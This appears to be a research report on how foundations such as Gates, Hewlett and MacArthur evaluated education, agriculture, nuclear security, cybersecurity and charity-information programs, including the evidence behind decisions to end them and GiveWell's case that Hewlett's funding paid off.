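Some of the reforms outlasted the grants. Pittsburgh dropped its merit pay and Hillsborough dropped its peer evaluators, but all the sites planned to keep rating teachers on more than one measure. State law now required some of this, so the districts' plans to keep it don't prove that they found it useful.

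### The small high schools

The teacher strategy replaced an earlier effort to improve American high schools, in many cases by making them smaller. The foundation gave over $2 billion to that effort, starting in about 2000. The extra money was meant to last a few years, after which each school would teach much better and cost no more per student than before.

In the 2009 letter, Bill Gates wrote that many of the small schools "did not improve students' achievement in any significant way". Many had better attendance and graduation rates than similar schools, but the foundation wanted students to graduate ready for college, and by that standard, Gates wrote, "in most cases, we fell short". He said the foundation had done better at starting new schools than at changing existing ones. It planned to keep funding copies of the most successful models, almost all of them charter schools, and otherwise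 concentrate on teachers. The letter gives no overall figures for the small schools' results, and Gates acknowledged that it is hard to test scientifically what works in schools.

New York City, where the foundation had put $150 million into small schools, was an exception. When Bill Gates presented the new direction in November 2008, he cited a 2006 graduation rate that was 18 percentage points higher at New York's small schools, according to Chalkbeat's *Gates NYC grad rates are good but students not college ready* (2008). Such a gap can be misleading, because students who apply to a new small school may differ from those who don't. The foundation ended its small-schools giving in 2008 because too few students were ready for college, according to Chalkbeat's *Report again finds graduation rate gains at city's small schools*.

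MDRC, a research firm in New York, was gathering much better evidence from a study of 123 small schools in the city that did not select students by their grades. Of these, 105 had more applicants than places, so the city chose among applicants by lottery. Bloom and Unterman explain in *Sustained Positive Effects on Graduation Rates* that, in a large enough sample, lottery winners and losers are the same on average before they start high school, so researchers can attribute later differences to the schools. The lottery therefore gave MDRC good reason to believe that its two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, which RAND had to assume about the groups it compared.

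MDRC's first report, in June 2010, covered about 21,000 students who entered ninth grade between 2005 and 2008. Among those old enough to have graduated, nearly 69% of the small-school students had done so, compared with roughly 62% of the control group, according to Chalkbeat's *City's small high schools lift graduation rates, report concludes* (2010). This 7-point gain is much smaller than the 18 points in the speech, although the two figures cover different students and comparisons. MDRC's figure is also much better evidence, and the US Department of Education's education research reviewers later gave its work on these schools their highest rating.

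Students in the control group attended more than 200 other high schools, which varied widely in quality. MDRC's comparison was therefore a harder test for the small schools than a comparison with the large, failing schools they had replaced.

The results on college, which the foundation cared about most, took longer. MDRC's *Long-Term Findings Show New York City's Small High Schools Boost Postsecondary Enrollment* reports that the schools raised the share of students who went straight to college by 9.5 percentage points. Their effect on college completion is less clear. Chalkbeat's *New York City's experiment with small high schools helped students* (2019) reports that the latest MDRC results at the time showed no clear effect, perhaps because some students take more than four years to finish. MDRC's long-term study followed students for six years after they were due to leave high school,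 and MDRC announced it as showing a boost to "Postsecondary Enrollment and Graduation Rates".

### Ending a strategy before the evidence arrives

The foundation could not have had these results in 2008, because the first students in MDRC's study started high school in fall 2005 and were due to graduate in 2009. Those who started in 2008 were due to graduate in 2012, so a six-year follow-up of that group could not end before 2018. A foundation that reviews its strategies about every five years will often have to decide about a schools program before anyone can measure the outcome it wants.

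That doesn't prove the decision was wrong. New York received only about $150 million of the $2 billion, or 7.5%, and its lotteries don't show how small schools did in other cities. Bill Gates had also noticed that new schools did better than converted ones, and New York's were new. The evidence suggests that the foundation was right to doubt the strategy as a whole but too quick to end the part that was working. If it spread the New York money evenly over 2002 to 2008, it spent roughly $25 million a year there, so two more years would have cost about $50 million. It later spent at least four times that on the Intensive Partnerships, which had no clear benefit for students.

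This comparison benefits from hindsight, and nobody knows whether another $50 million would have produced schools as good as the first ones. The schools already open could continue without Gates funding, so the main loss was probably schools that never opened. But even in 2008, the foundation had reason to treat New York separately, because it already knew that graduation rates there were unusually good.

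The foundation kept paying for MDRC's research after it stopped funding the schools, which was good practice because the results were still useful to New York and to other funders. A foundation can also work out at the start when it will first be able to measure its main outcome, and put off any final decision about the most promising part of a program until then. The drawback is that a program that looks weak in its early years usually is weak, and the money could go to something better. The case for waiting is strongest when a good study is already under way and will have results soon, as in New York.

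### The Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa

The Gates and Rockefeller foundations created the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA) in 2006 to help small farmers grow and sell more, mainly through better seeds, more fertilizer and easier access to markets. In the 2009 letter, Bill Gates described a much broader goal for the foundation's farming work, which was for 150 million very poor farming households across sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia to be earning three times as much by 2025. AGRA's main goal for 2017 to 2021 was to raise incomes and improve food security for 9 million small farmers. AGRA's donors commissioned an evaluation from Mathematica, an American research firm, which concluded in 2022 that AGRA had not met that goal.

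Gates kept funding AGRA. The organization adopted a new five-year strategy and dropped "Green Revolution" from its name.

AGRA's missed target is weaker evidence of failure than RAND's results were for the teacher program. Farmers' incomes depend heavily on rainfall, crop prices and government subsidies, so AGRA could have helped many farmers and still fallen short, or reached its goal in a run of good years without contributing much. To measure AGRA's effect, an evaluator would need to estimate what would have happened without it, which is easier for seed distribution than for its work on national policy. The decision to continue is therefore defensible, but AGRA and its donors presumably chose a goal they thought it could reach, so missing it should have made them less confident in the plan.

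## What did evaluators find in programs on nuclear weapons and cybersecurity?

Hewlett and MacArthur commissioned evaluations of three programs to prevent nuclear war or strengthen cybersecurity. The evaluators found believable contributions to particular policies and to a growing group of cyber experts, but little evidence that the programs had made a catastrophe less likely. Such programs have no simple measure of success like a graduation rate. The disasters they aim to prevent are rare, so a decade without one is little evidence that a program worked, and most of their grantees try to influence policies that many others are also trying to influence. AI safety funders face the same difficulties. The evaluators also told MacArthur that its nuclear strategy was not on course to reach its goals. That finding is more trustworthy than most of the praise in these evaluations, because many interviewees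 had reasons to be positive.

### Hewlett's Nuclear Security Initiative

Hewlett returned to funding nuclear security in 2008, when progress looked possible. A year earlier, four American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had called for a world free of nuclear weapons, and voters were about to elect Barack Obama, who had taken an interest in the subject as a senator. By 2014 the foundation had made 128 grants worth $24.7 million, with more than half of the money going to five organizations. Its grants came to less than $250,000 for each of its more than 100 policy targets, which included Senate approval of treaties, agreements between the US and Russia, and changes within NATO.

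The final evaluation was ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). The evaluators interviewed 35 people: 15 grantees, 7 Hewlett staff or advisers, 4 people who worked for other funders, and 9 experts or leaders in the field. They also analyzed 720 reports by grantees and program officers, read articles and websites, and held a focus group with four evaluation experts.

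The evaluators' most prominent finding was about New START, a 2010 treaty in which the US and Russia agreed to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. Before the initiative, funders had mostly paid for research, and organizations often published reports on issues that no policymaker was considering. Hewlett added money for advocacy and communications, and its staff brought the groups together to divide up the work. It also paid the Ploughshares Fund, another nuclear funder, to coordinate the campaign for the treaty. One grantee used its Hewlett grant to employ a half-time communications officer, who recruited new organizations into the campaign.

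This is decent evidence that Hewlett strengthened the campaign, but the evidence that the campaign changed the outcome is weaker. Interviewees said the treaty could easily have failed, but most of them were grantees, staff or advisers of a foundation that had backed it. The list of interviewees has no separate category for the senators and officials who decided on it. Many interviewees also didn't know that Hewlett had paid for Ploughshares's coordinating role, so they could hardly judge how much that money mattered.

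ORS Impact could identify Hewlett's role more easily where few others were involved. Companies that sell nuclear power plants adopted a code of conduct on safety, the environment and the spread of weapons after work by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of Hewlett's anchor grantees. Interviewees described the code as "unique" to Hewlett. In Turkey and Brazil, Hewlett was a main funder of nuclear policy groups where there had been few or none. Hewlett has a better claim to credit for these results than for New START, but they are smaller, because the code doesn't bind governments and a country's leaders may not listen to its new experts.

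The evaluators thought Hewlett's targets were far too ambitious for the time and money available. For example, Hewlett kept aiming for Senate approval of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear test explosions, even after some interviewees believed this was no longer possible. The evaluators thought staff should have looked for smaller things to achieve in the meantime.

Hewlett always intended the initiative to be temporary but set no end date at the start. Other funders told the evaluators that the exit felt abrupt and secretive. They had shared their plans with Hewlett for years, but it had not consulted them before deciding to leave.

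### Why the evaluators doubted the 80% figure

Grantees reported to Hewlett on whether they had met their grant targets, and program officers reviewed the reports. By this count, over 80% of grants met their targets. ORS Impact doubted that the reports were candid, because a grantee that admitted missing a target might lose future funding. Program officers also had little reason to be strict, because they worked closely with the anchor grantees and a failed grant could reflect badly on the officer who had recommended it.

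The figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the evaluation. If the initiative's targets were unrealistic, it is unclear how so many grants succeeded. Perhaps individual grants had much easier targets, such as publishing a report or holding a meeting. Otherwise, the reports of their success must have been too generous.

Even if the 80% figure had been accurate, it wouldn't have helped the staff much. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether the politics have changed or whether a grantee should try something else. The evaluators also couldn't tell how the reports had influenced Hewlett's decisions. They recommended asking grantees directly about such changes and discussing the answers with them. Grantees would still want to sound successful, but they would find it easier to admit that Congress had lost interest than that their own project had failed.

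### Progress before a policy win

ORS Impact wanted Hewlett to set targets for interim outcomes that should make a later policy win more likely, such as a stronger alliance of advocacy groups or a better relationship with officials. When the evaluators first asked about relations between the US and China, and about agreements within NATO, grantees said the work had stalled or failed. When the evaluators asked again, grantees described important changes, such as progress toward a common language in which American and Chinese experts could discuss nuclear security. The grantees had not thought to mention these changes earlier because nobody had set them as targets.

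These may have been real achievements that poorly chosen targets missed. But almost any seven-year project will improve a few relationships, and a grantee asked twice for signs of progress will usually find some.

The comparison with an iceberg also doesn't show that quiet preparation usually leads to a treaty, even if nearly all treaties depend on years of it. Suppose campaigners spend years preparing for 50 treaties and governments adopt 5 of them. All 5 adopted treaties were well prepared, but so were the 45 that failed, so good preparation led to a treaty only 10% of the time.

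Interim outcomes are better evidence when a funder says in advance what they are, when they should appear and what they should make possible next. An evaluator can then check whether both the outcomes and the next steps occurred. MacArthur came closer to doing this in its own nuclear program.

### MacArthur's Nuclear Challenges program

This program was one of MacArthur's time-limited "big bets". It aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the essential materials for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate the world's existing stocks. Between October 2014 and June 2020, the foundation made 228 grants totaling $100.8 million to 88 organizations. The grantees developed policy proposals, briefed officials, trained experts and arranged unofficial talks between countries that had little contact with each other.

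MacArthur expected that by 2025 this work would help stabilize the system of treaties and norms that limits nuclear weapons. A stable system would then allow countries to negotiate an agreement on nuclear material by 2030. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, MacArthur put more money into protecting existing treaties but did not significantly change its methods or the results it expected.

ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) tested this plan. The evaluators conducted 146 interviews, surveyed grantees and held four focus groups. They also hired other organizations to analyze the voting records of members of Congress and their tweets about nuclear weapons.

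The evaluators mainly tested whether there was a "line of sight" to the goals, meaning that progress so far showed a clear likelihood of reaching them. They checked whether each step in the theory of change was happening and whether it was likely to lead to the next.

| Step in MacArthur's plan | Expected by | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|
| Grantees produce good proposals, inform officials and keep talks going | Short term | Good evidence that this was happening |
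| The system of nuclear treaties and norms becomes stable | 2025 | The system was considerably weaker than when the program began |
| Countries negotiate an agreement on nuclear material | 2030 | Work toward a treaty banning new production had stalled |
| Production ends and stocks disappear | No date | World stocks had changed only slightly |

The evaluators used four measures of stability. No new country had acquired nuclear weapons and the number of weapons worldwide had not risen significantly, but the evaluators could find no link between these results and MacArthur's grants. The other two measures had worsened. The US had withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal and from a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, and was leaving the Treaty on Open Skies. Statements by political leaders also suggested that they saw the system as unstable.

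Stocks of nuclear material were also a poor guide to the program's effect. Estimated stocks of highly enriched uranium fell from 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 tonnes in 2019, but the 2019 estimate could be wrong by 130 tonnes in either direction. Any fall came mainly from the US and Russia disposing of material their armed forces didn't need.

ORS Impact classified most of the progress on treaties as "palliative", meaning that it slowed a decline without stopping it. For example, after the US left the Iran deal, grantees worked with European governments to preserve the rest of it. One grantee recalled that MacArthur and others preferred a slow death for the deal to a quick one. That may have been sensible, but palliative gains are especially hard to verify, because an evaluator has to show that things would otherwise have become worse faster.

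The missing line of sight had several possible explanations. The political environment was hostile, the data may have been too weak to show what the grants had achieved, and the theory of change may have had gaps. The evaluators also found problems that MacArthur could have fixed. It had spread its grants over many loosely connected topics. Several grantees knew little about the overall strategy when they received their money. Most grantees could reach officials but not the political leaders who make the main decisions, and MacArthur wasn't funding any effort to put public pressure on those leaders.

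ORS Impact put no number on "clear likelihood", which is an important limit of the test. Readers can't tell whether it thought the chance of an agreement by 2030 was 20% or almost zero, and that difference matters to a funder willing to back long shots. But ORS Impact's pessimism looks reasonable, because by 2024 nuclear tensions had risen and US policy was moving away from arms control and toward a larger arsenal.

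### Why MacArthur left and what happened next

MacArthur reviewed the strategy in late 2020 and decided to stop funding nuclear work altogether. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the program, said they "did not see a line of sight" to its goals in the time available. The evaluators, who had not recommended leaving, had advised MacArthur to revise its theory of change before making many new grants and had listed openings for further work, such as rules for new types of nuclear reactor.

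The MacArthur Foundation warns in its summary of the evaluation that the evaluators did not assess the wider nuclear field or grantees' work in general, and that applying the findings more broadly is "a misuse of this report". The warning is fair, because the evaluators tested whether one set of grants was likely to achieve two goals by fixed dates. Work to prevent an accidental launch, for instance, could be worth funding even if countries never agree on what to do about plutonium.

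By the same reasoning, the lack of a path to its goals was a good reason for MacArthur to end or redesign the big bet, but not enough to justify leaving the field. MacArthur's other priorities probably mattered too. The foundation describes the evaluation as only one of several inputs to its review, and it had a new president, who later expected to keep funding climate work after the climate bet ended.

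An opinion piece in The Hill suggested that MacArthur may have lost faith in gradual arms control, and that Hewlett and six other departing funders evidently had. This is doubtful for Hewlett, at least, because it had planned a temporary program from the beginning, and other funders understood that it wanted to turn to different priorities.

MacArthur's last $30 million or so for nuclear work went to a closing ("capstone") program that ended in 2024. *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers nearly $26 million of this. ORS Impact again worked on the evaluation, which used 62 interviews over 20 months, 32 with grantees and 30 with outside experts, funders and others.

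| Aim of the grants | Amount | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organizations into the field | $5.5M | Mixed progress |
| Challenge the theory that nuclear weapons keep the peace by deterring attack | $4.3M | Some progress |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power to limit climate change | $3.1M | Some progress |
| Support the organizations the field relies on most | $12.8M | Good progress |

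These ratings are rather generous. The scale runs from "no progress" through "some" and "mixed" to "good", so it has no rating for an area that got worse. The support for core organizations was meant to help them become financially secure and replace MacArthur's money over the long term. Nearly half of the ten organizations had found some replacement funding, of any size, and most of them worried about whether they could continue as before. That seems closer to mixed progress than to good.

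MacArthur's departure also worked against the aims of its last grants. Some grantees said women and people of color who had recently entered the field were among the first to leave, partly because funding was scarce. The researchers questioning deterrence had only about two years, too little time to produce much rigorous work.

MacArthur's exit was a serious loss for the field. It had been the largest funder since 2016 and gave around $20 million a year, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. John Tierney wrote "with considerable urgency" to supporters of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, one of the larger grantees, about what the decision would mean for the center. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, the arms control expert Michael Krepon said the exit came at a bad time, when American relations with both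 Russia and China were strained. The Arms Control Association later described the Carnegie Corporation, one of its own donors, as the largest private funder of nuclear weapons policy work.

Nobody has published a count of the jobs and organizations that disappeared because of the exit. The capstone interviews ended in July 2024, so grantees described what they feared more than what happened after the money ran out. A follow-up study around 2027 could cheaply establish what happened, and would be useful to any funder that dominates a small field.

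### Hewlett's Cyber Initiative

Hewlett's Cyber Initiative ran from 2014 to 2023 and spent $163.6 million, with $157 million going to 344 grants and $6.6 million to contracts. Its staff wanted to build a field of experts who understood both technology and policy, rather than win particular policies, because few people understood both and technology experts and policy experts sometimes distrusted each other. The staff began with $15 million each for MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, which together received 29% of the grant money. They also paid to train journalists and funded think tanks, including Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy also funded.

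A goal like this avoids some of the trouble with Hewlett's nuclear targets, because a foundation can count new courses, graduates and researchers within ten years. But the new experts will make people safer only if governments and companies make better decisions with their help. That is the hardest part to achieve, and these counts don't test it.

Hewlett paid for evaluations throughout the initiative. The consulting firm Camber Collective reviewed the initiative's progress in 2016. Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of network building Cyber 2018* (2018) reported that networks of cyber experts already existed but often weren't connected to one another and often weren't informing policy. The final evaluation, Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), drew on internal documents, earlier studies, survey data, and interviews with Hewlett's staff, its consultants,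 other funders and a sample of grantees.

The evaluators found a stronger and better connected field. Enrollment in cyber programs had risen at the universities Hewlett funded, and other universities had started their own programs. Journalists understood the subject better. But employers still had limited demand for graduates with expertise in cyber policy, and technical and policy experts were still divided, though less than before. Interviewees disagreed about whether policymakers' understanding of cyber issues had improved.

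They also disagreed about Hewlett's size. Some thought its large early grants had discouraged other funders, who may have concluded that the field didn't need them. Informing Change replied that few foundations will take risks on work with such uncertain effects, so it made sense for Hewlett to go first. Both could be right, since a funder can start alone and still invite others to help plan the work. The disagreement matters because the evaluators couldn't say whether the think tanks had enough money to survive without Hewlett.

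The Hewlett Foundation described the results of its Cyber Initiative more favorably than its evaluators had. Its closing statement, *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, calls the initiative "indispensable" to building the field, though it concedes that this is hard to prove. It quotes the evaluators as finding strong support for the view that the initiative played "a unique and critical role". The corresponding sentence in the evaluators' executive summary makes a weaker claim, crediting Hewlett with "significant impacts". The foundation also predicts that what it helped to build "will persist and thrive", although the evaluators had doubts about the think tanks.

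### Judging a contribution without a control group

The evaluators of all three programs looked for particular changes and asked what had contributed to them. According to the interview questions published by the MacArthur Foundation (2021), when a grantee gave an example of its influence, the interviewer asked when the change had happened and what had contributed to it. The evaluators then tried to confirm the account with officials, documents or voting records.

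Japan's plutonium policy is one of the more convincing cases of a grantee's influence. Japan had a nuclear agreement with the US that either country could renegotiate after 30 years, in 2018. In 2015, one of MacArthur's grantees saw this as a chance to press Japan to reduce its large stock of plutonium. In July 2018 the Japanese government publicly recognized for the first time that it needed to reduce the stock, and a policy statement later that year included some of the grantee's specific recommendations. Former US officials confirmed that the grantee had been influential. The timing fits and the wording is hard to explain by coincidence, but the evaluators interviewed no officials from non-Western governments, so they spoke to no one in the Japanese government, which made the decision.

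Credit is harder to assign for the closure of a plant in South Carolina that would have turned surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. MacArthur's grantees had argued against the plant for years, and officials told ORS Impact that this work had shaped the debate. But by 2014 the estimated cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, which might have ended the project anyway. The grantees had publicized the costs, so the two explanations overlap. An official who had planned to keep funding the plant until a grantee's analysis changed their mind would be good evidence of the grantees' influence.

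MacArthur paid for fellows to work in congressional offices. In the Congress of 2019 to 2021, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the Senate. The evaluators said they couldn't tell how far the fellows had caused this. Senators who already cared about nuclear weapons were probably more likely to want a fellow, so the figure may overstate the fellows' effect. The voting data went back to 2009, so a better test would compare what each senator did before and after hosting. MacArthur could also have assigned fellows by lottery among the offices that applied, although with only 18 fellows the result would have been imprecise.

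The growth in cyber courses has the same problem. Hewlett asks whether it created the interest in the field or benefited from it, and answers that it did both. Cyberattacks were becoming a larger concern for governments and companies during the period, so enrollment would probably have risen somewhat without Hewlett. An evaluator could compare growth at the three universities that received $15 million with growth at similar ones that didn't. If Hewlett's example inspired the other universities, this comparison would underestimate its effect, but it would still be better than asking grantees whether the money had helped.

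### How independent the evaluators were

MacArthur has been unusually open about how its evaluators worked, so outsiders can judge how independent they were. According to the methods annex from the MacArthur Foundation (2021), 87 of the 146 interviews were with grantees and 14 were with the congressional fellows, so 69% were with people whose work MacArthur paid for. The annex acknowledges that both groups might exaggerate their influence to keep that support. Another 24 interviews were with outside experts and only 21 with government officials. The evaluators mostly found those officials through grantees, who were free not to suggest anyone.

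MacArthur's staff also influenced the evidence. They reviewed all the interview questions and surveys, advised on whom to interview, and commented on early findings. The evaluators left out some grantees the program team preferred to exclude, for reasons such as medical leave or a grant that had just ended or was about to end. Excluding grantees because their grants were ending was probably meant kindly, but they had less funding to lose and might have been the most candid. A survey of all 118 grantees could have made up for some of this, but only 45% answered.

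The firm had reasons to keep foundations happy. It evaluated Hewlett's nuclear program in 2015 and worked for MacArthur from 2017 until the capstone ended. MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges* page calls it a "learning and evaluation partner" in a "collaborative process". Such a partner learns enough about the work to give useful advice, but may find it awkward to tell the staff that their plan is failing.

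In 2020 the evaluator gave MacArthur the bad news anyway. This suggests that paid evaluators can report bad news, and the news is more believable because nearly all the biases described above would have made the program look better. MacArthur's new leaders may have welcomed a reason to leave the field, but there is no published evidence that they influenced the findings. Evaluators who wanted to please them would probably not have filled several pages with ways to improve the strategy.

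Some of the evidence also came from sources that grantees couldn't influence so easily. Grantees and fellows described members of Congress who had become better informed. But the analysis of over 700 official Twitter accounts found that nuclear issues took up less than 1% of what members said publicly between 2016 and 2019. The number of members who often discussed these issues rose from 17 to 27, but most of them took positions that didn't support the principles MacArthur was trying to protect. The interviews alone would have given a much more favorable picture, although Twitter is a poor record of what politicians do in private.

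In its 2015 evaluation, ORS Impact explicitly declined to judge whether Hewlett's initiative had succeeded or failed, or to measure it by the number of policies it had won. ORS Impact instead asked "where and how" the foundation had made a difference, which assumes it had made one. The evaluators argued that policy work is unpredictable, that outside events often decide the result, and that change can take decades. These are good reasons not to blame staff for a failed treaty, but weaker reasons for giving no overall verdict, especially since the evaluators counted New START as a win.

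Five years later, the same firm told MacArthur clearly that its program in the same field was unlikely to reach its main goals. The difference was that MacArthur had set dates for those goals and asked directly whether the program was likely to reach them; politics had not become more predictable. Hewlett could have asked the same question about its main targets when it extended its initiative in 2011, while there was still time to drop the hopeless ones.

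## Can a program miss its goal and still have been worth funding?

In 2014 Hewlett ended the Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative, a program to get more Americans to choose charities by their results, because it was nowhere near its goal. One of the grantees, the charity evaluator GiveWell, replied that the program's effect on GiveWell alone had probably justified its cost. GiveWell agreed with Hewlett on most of the facts and thought that ending the program may have been right, but they disagreed about whether to judge a program by its target or by what its best grants achieved. GiveWell's claim holds up fairly well, but it is little evidence about the rest of the program, and a funder that looks only at its best grant can justify almost any program.

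### A goal of $20 billion a year

Hewlett launched the initiative in 2006. It wanted good information about charities' performance to influence 10% of individual donations in the US, or about $20 billion a year, by 2015. Hewlett Foundation and McKinsey & Company's *The Nonprofit Marketplace* (2008) explains the initiative's hypothesis that donors with better information would give more to the organizations doing the best work. For that to happen, the information had to exist, and donors had to want it and have an easy way to get it.

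GuideStar, which publishes information about charities, received $3.6 million from the initiative. Charity Navigator, which rates several thousand charities, received $575,000. GiveWell, which looks for the few charities that do the most good per dollar, received $500,000 over five years. These figures come from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hewlett Ends Effort to Get Donors to Make Dispassionate Choices on Giving* (2014), which put the cost of the whole initiative at $12 million over eight years. The Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of the Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative* (2011) gives about $16.5 million since 2001, which presumably includes grants made before the initiative launched.

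### The evidence against the program

The first bad news came from Hope Consulting's *Money for Good* (2010), which Hewlett helped pay for. The firm surveyed 4,000 people with household incomes above $80,000, the income group that made about three quarters of individual donations. Of the respondents, 85% said they paid close attention to charities' performance. But only 35% had researched any gift in the past year, 21% had looked into performance, and 3% had based a gift on how charities compared. Most who did research were deciding whether to give to one particular charity.

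Donors were also loyal. Hope Consulting estimated that only 14% of affluent donors' giving, about $25 billion a year, was open to switching to a different charity. To reach $20 billion through switching alone, Hewlett would have needed to influence 80% of that money. New donations and less affluent donors could have supplied some of the total, but the goal was very ambitious. A follow-up study, GuideStar and Hope Consulting's *Money For Good II*, estimated that about $15 billion a year could be shifted.

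How badly Hewlett missed depends on what "influenced" means. Fay Twersky, who ran the Hewlett office responsible for the initiative, told Caroline Hartnell of *Alliance* magazine that the goal was to move 10% of individual giving from less effective organizations to highly effective ones, which is much harder than the written goal. A donor who looks up a charity's results and then gives as planned might count toward the written goal but not toward Twersky's version. On the loosest reading, the 21% of donors who researched performance already exceeded the target, though that figure counts people rather than dollars, and much of what they read was probably poor.

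In August 2011 the Hewlett Foundation advertised for an outside evaluator, with a budget of up to $200,000, and hired the consulting firm Arabella Advisors. When the foundation announced the closure, it summarized Arabella's 2012 evaluation as showing that the grants had "not made much of a dent" in donors' habits.

Arabella had little useful data for its evaluation. Each year Hewlett tracked the money given through good charity websites, how much people used those sites, the number of charity profiles, and the number of data links between the main sites. Only the first was much use for studying donations. Hewlett had no survey of donors to use as a baseline until 2010, and in 2011 it was still looking for a way to measure their behavior over time. Arabella could show that few donors chose charities by their performance, but without an earlier baseline it would have struggled to tell whether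 the share had risen since 2006. The forecast that Hewlett would miss its target was much safer, because even if the 3% had doubled by 2015, it would have been well short of 10%.

### Evidence or a new president?

Paul Brest, the president who had championed the initiative, retired in late 2012. Larry Kramer replaced him, and Twersky and a new program officer, Lindsay Louie, arrived at about the same time.

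William Schambra, who directed a center on philanthropy at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, thought this mattered more than the evidence. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hewlett Foundation Should Be More Open About Shuttered Program* (2014), Schambra pointed out that Hewlett had responded to the 2010 survey by doing more, and a year later began supporting Charity Navigator's work on reporting charities' results. As late as 2012, according to Charity Navigator's president, Brest called this "the most important work being done in the nonprofit sector". By 2014 Hewlett was using the same survey as a reason to stop. Schambra also complained that the evaluation Hewlett published was "severely redacted and ambiguous". Schambra had long opposed this style of philanthropy, though, and was glad to see the program end.

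Twersky replied in a letter to the Chronicle. In the excerpt the Hewlett Foundation published, Twersky explained that the new team had taken a fresh look at the initiative, with several more years of experience and the Arabella evaluation to go on as well as the survey. Twersky also told Hartnell it was "not true" that the change of president had driven the decision. Twersky had led the analysis and recommended closure, and the budget for improving philanthropy had stayed the same.

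Twersky has the better case on whether the evidence mattered. Hewlett commissioned the evaluation while Brest was still president. The new team also reviewed a second strategy from Brest's time, which funded research on how foundations can give well, and Hewlett kept it after a favorable evaluation in 2013. A president who simply disliked Brest's ideas would probably have cut both. But Schambra seems right about the timing. The evaluation was due in March 2012, months before Brest left, and Hewlett didn't end the program until new people had arrived.

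The published excerpt from Twersky's letter doesn't mention the redactions. They could be innocent, because the 2011 advertisement, written before anyone knew the results, stated that Hewlett and the evaluator would decide together whether to redact parts of the public version. But Hewlett had also asked the evaluator to judge Hewlett's own staff and strategy. Hiding criticism of a small charity is reasonable, but hiding findings about donors or Hewlett would mainly protect Hewlett. Readers of a heavily redacted report can't tell which kind of finding was removed.

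### GiveWell's reply and Hewlett's answer

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later Open Philanthropy, called the 10% goal "unrealistic and unnecessary" in GiveWell's August 2014 response, *Thoughts on the end of Hewlett's Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative*.

GiveWell had been making this argument for years, so it wasn't an excuse invented after the program failed. GiveWell's *The Money for Good study* (2010) used the raw survey data to estimate that donors who might want GiveWell's research gave between $554 million and $4.1 billion a year, depending on how strictly it defined this group. An evaluator could do a lot of good by serving this minority well and ignoring everyone else.

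Karnofsky also argued that the program's effect on GiveWell alone would probably influence enough donations to justify the $12 million. Hewlett gave GiveWell $100,000 in late 2008, the first grant GiveWell had received from a foundation. GiveWell was then almost unknown, had made a major mistake, and wasn't sure it could raise enough to keep operating. Karnofsky described the grant as crucial, partly because Hewlett's name made GiveWell more credible to other donors.

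GiveWell disclosed that it had an interest in this verdict. It was still receiving around $100,000 a year from Hewlett, out of expected revenue of more than $1.5 million, and hoped for more. The argument could also help its reputation, because it presents GiveWell as the program's great success. The money gave Karnofsky a reason to flatter Hewlett, so his criticism of Hewlett's strategy is more believable than his praise.

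Louie, answering for Hewlett in the comments, accepted that the target may have been unrealistic but said it had still been a helpful guide, because Hewlett had no sign of being "even directionally on track". She was also glad that Hewlett's grants would lead to much larger sums of better giving through GiveWell. Hewlett accepted GiveWell's main point but didn't think it was enough to save the program. Kramer similarly argued in a letter published by the Hewlett Foundation that the strategy had failed, not the grantees. Kramer later told Albilal in *Funder's Forum* that the grantees "did exactly what we asked", but donors did not respond.

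Hewlett's answer is stronger for deciding what to fund next, because GiveWell didn't succeed by following Hewlett's plan. Jacob Harold, the program officer before Louie, had encouraged GiveWell to feed its research into sites such as GuideStar, which he thought more promising than building its own website and audience. GiveWell never built the data feed and kept building its own audience. Hewlett deserves credit for finding GiveWell and not pushing it too hard, but there is little reason to think that a few million dollars more for the same strategy would have produced a second GiveWell.

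### Does GiveWell's success cover the cost?

Whether the past spending was worthwhile is a separate matter, and simple arithmetic helps. Let *M* be the money GiveWell has directed to charities, and *s* the share of it that GiveWell would not have directed without Hewlett. Let *g* be the extra good done by each of those dollars. To find *g*, take the good a dollar did through GiveWell, subtract the good it would have done where the donor would otherwise have given it, and divide by the good Hewlett could have done with a dollar elsewhere. The program breaks even when:

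*s* × *g* × *M* = $12 million

GiveWell's running total (2019) was more than $3.5 billion in September 2026. If *g* is 1, Hewlett needs credit for only 0.34% of that to pass the test. It would have needed 0.6% when the total was $2 billion, so the test gets easier as the total grows.

| Extra good per dollar moved (*g*) | Share needed to cover $12 million | Share needed to cover $16.5 million |
|---|---|---|
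| 0.1 | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.34% | 0.47% |
| 5 | 0.07% | 0.09% |

The value of *g* would be 0.1 if donors would otherwise have picked charities 90% as good as GiveWell's, and Hewlett's other grants were as good as GiveWell's. It would be 5 if GiveWell's charities did six times as much good per dollar as both the donors' usual choices and Hewlett's other grants. GiveWell estimates that its 2025 grants were on average 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark. That figure can't simply replace *g*, because the benchmark doesn't measure the value of what these donors would otherwise have supported.

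The shares in the table are small. If Hewlett's support lowered GiveWell's chance of closing in its early years by one percentage point, and nobody would have replaced GiveWell, then *s* is 1%. Or suppose GiveWell would have survived anyway but grown a little later. It directed $427 million in 2025, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), which is about $1.2 million a day. If Hewlett brought all of GiveWell's growth forward by just over ten days, GiveWell has directed an extra $12 million by now.

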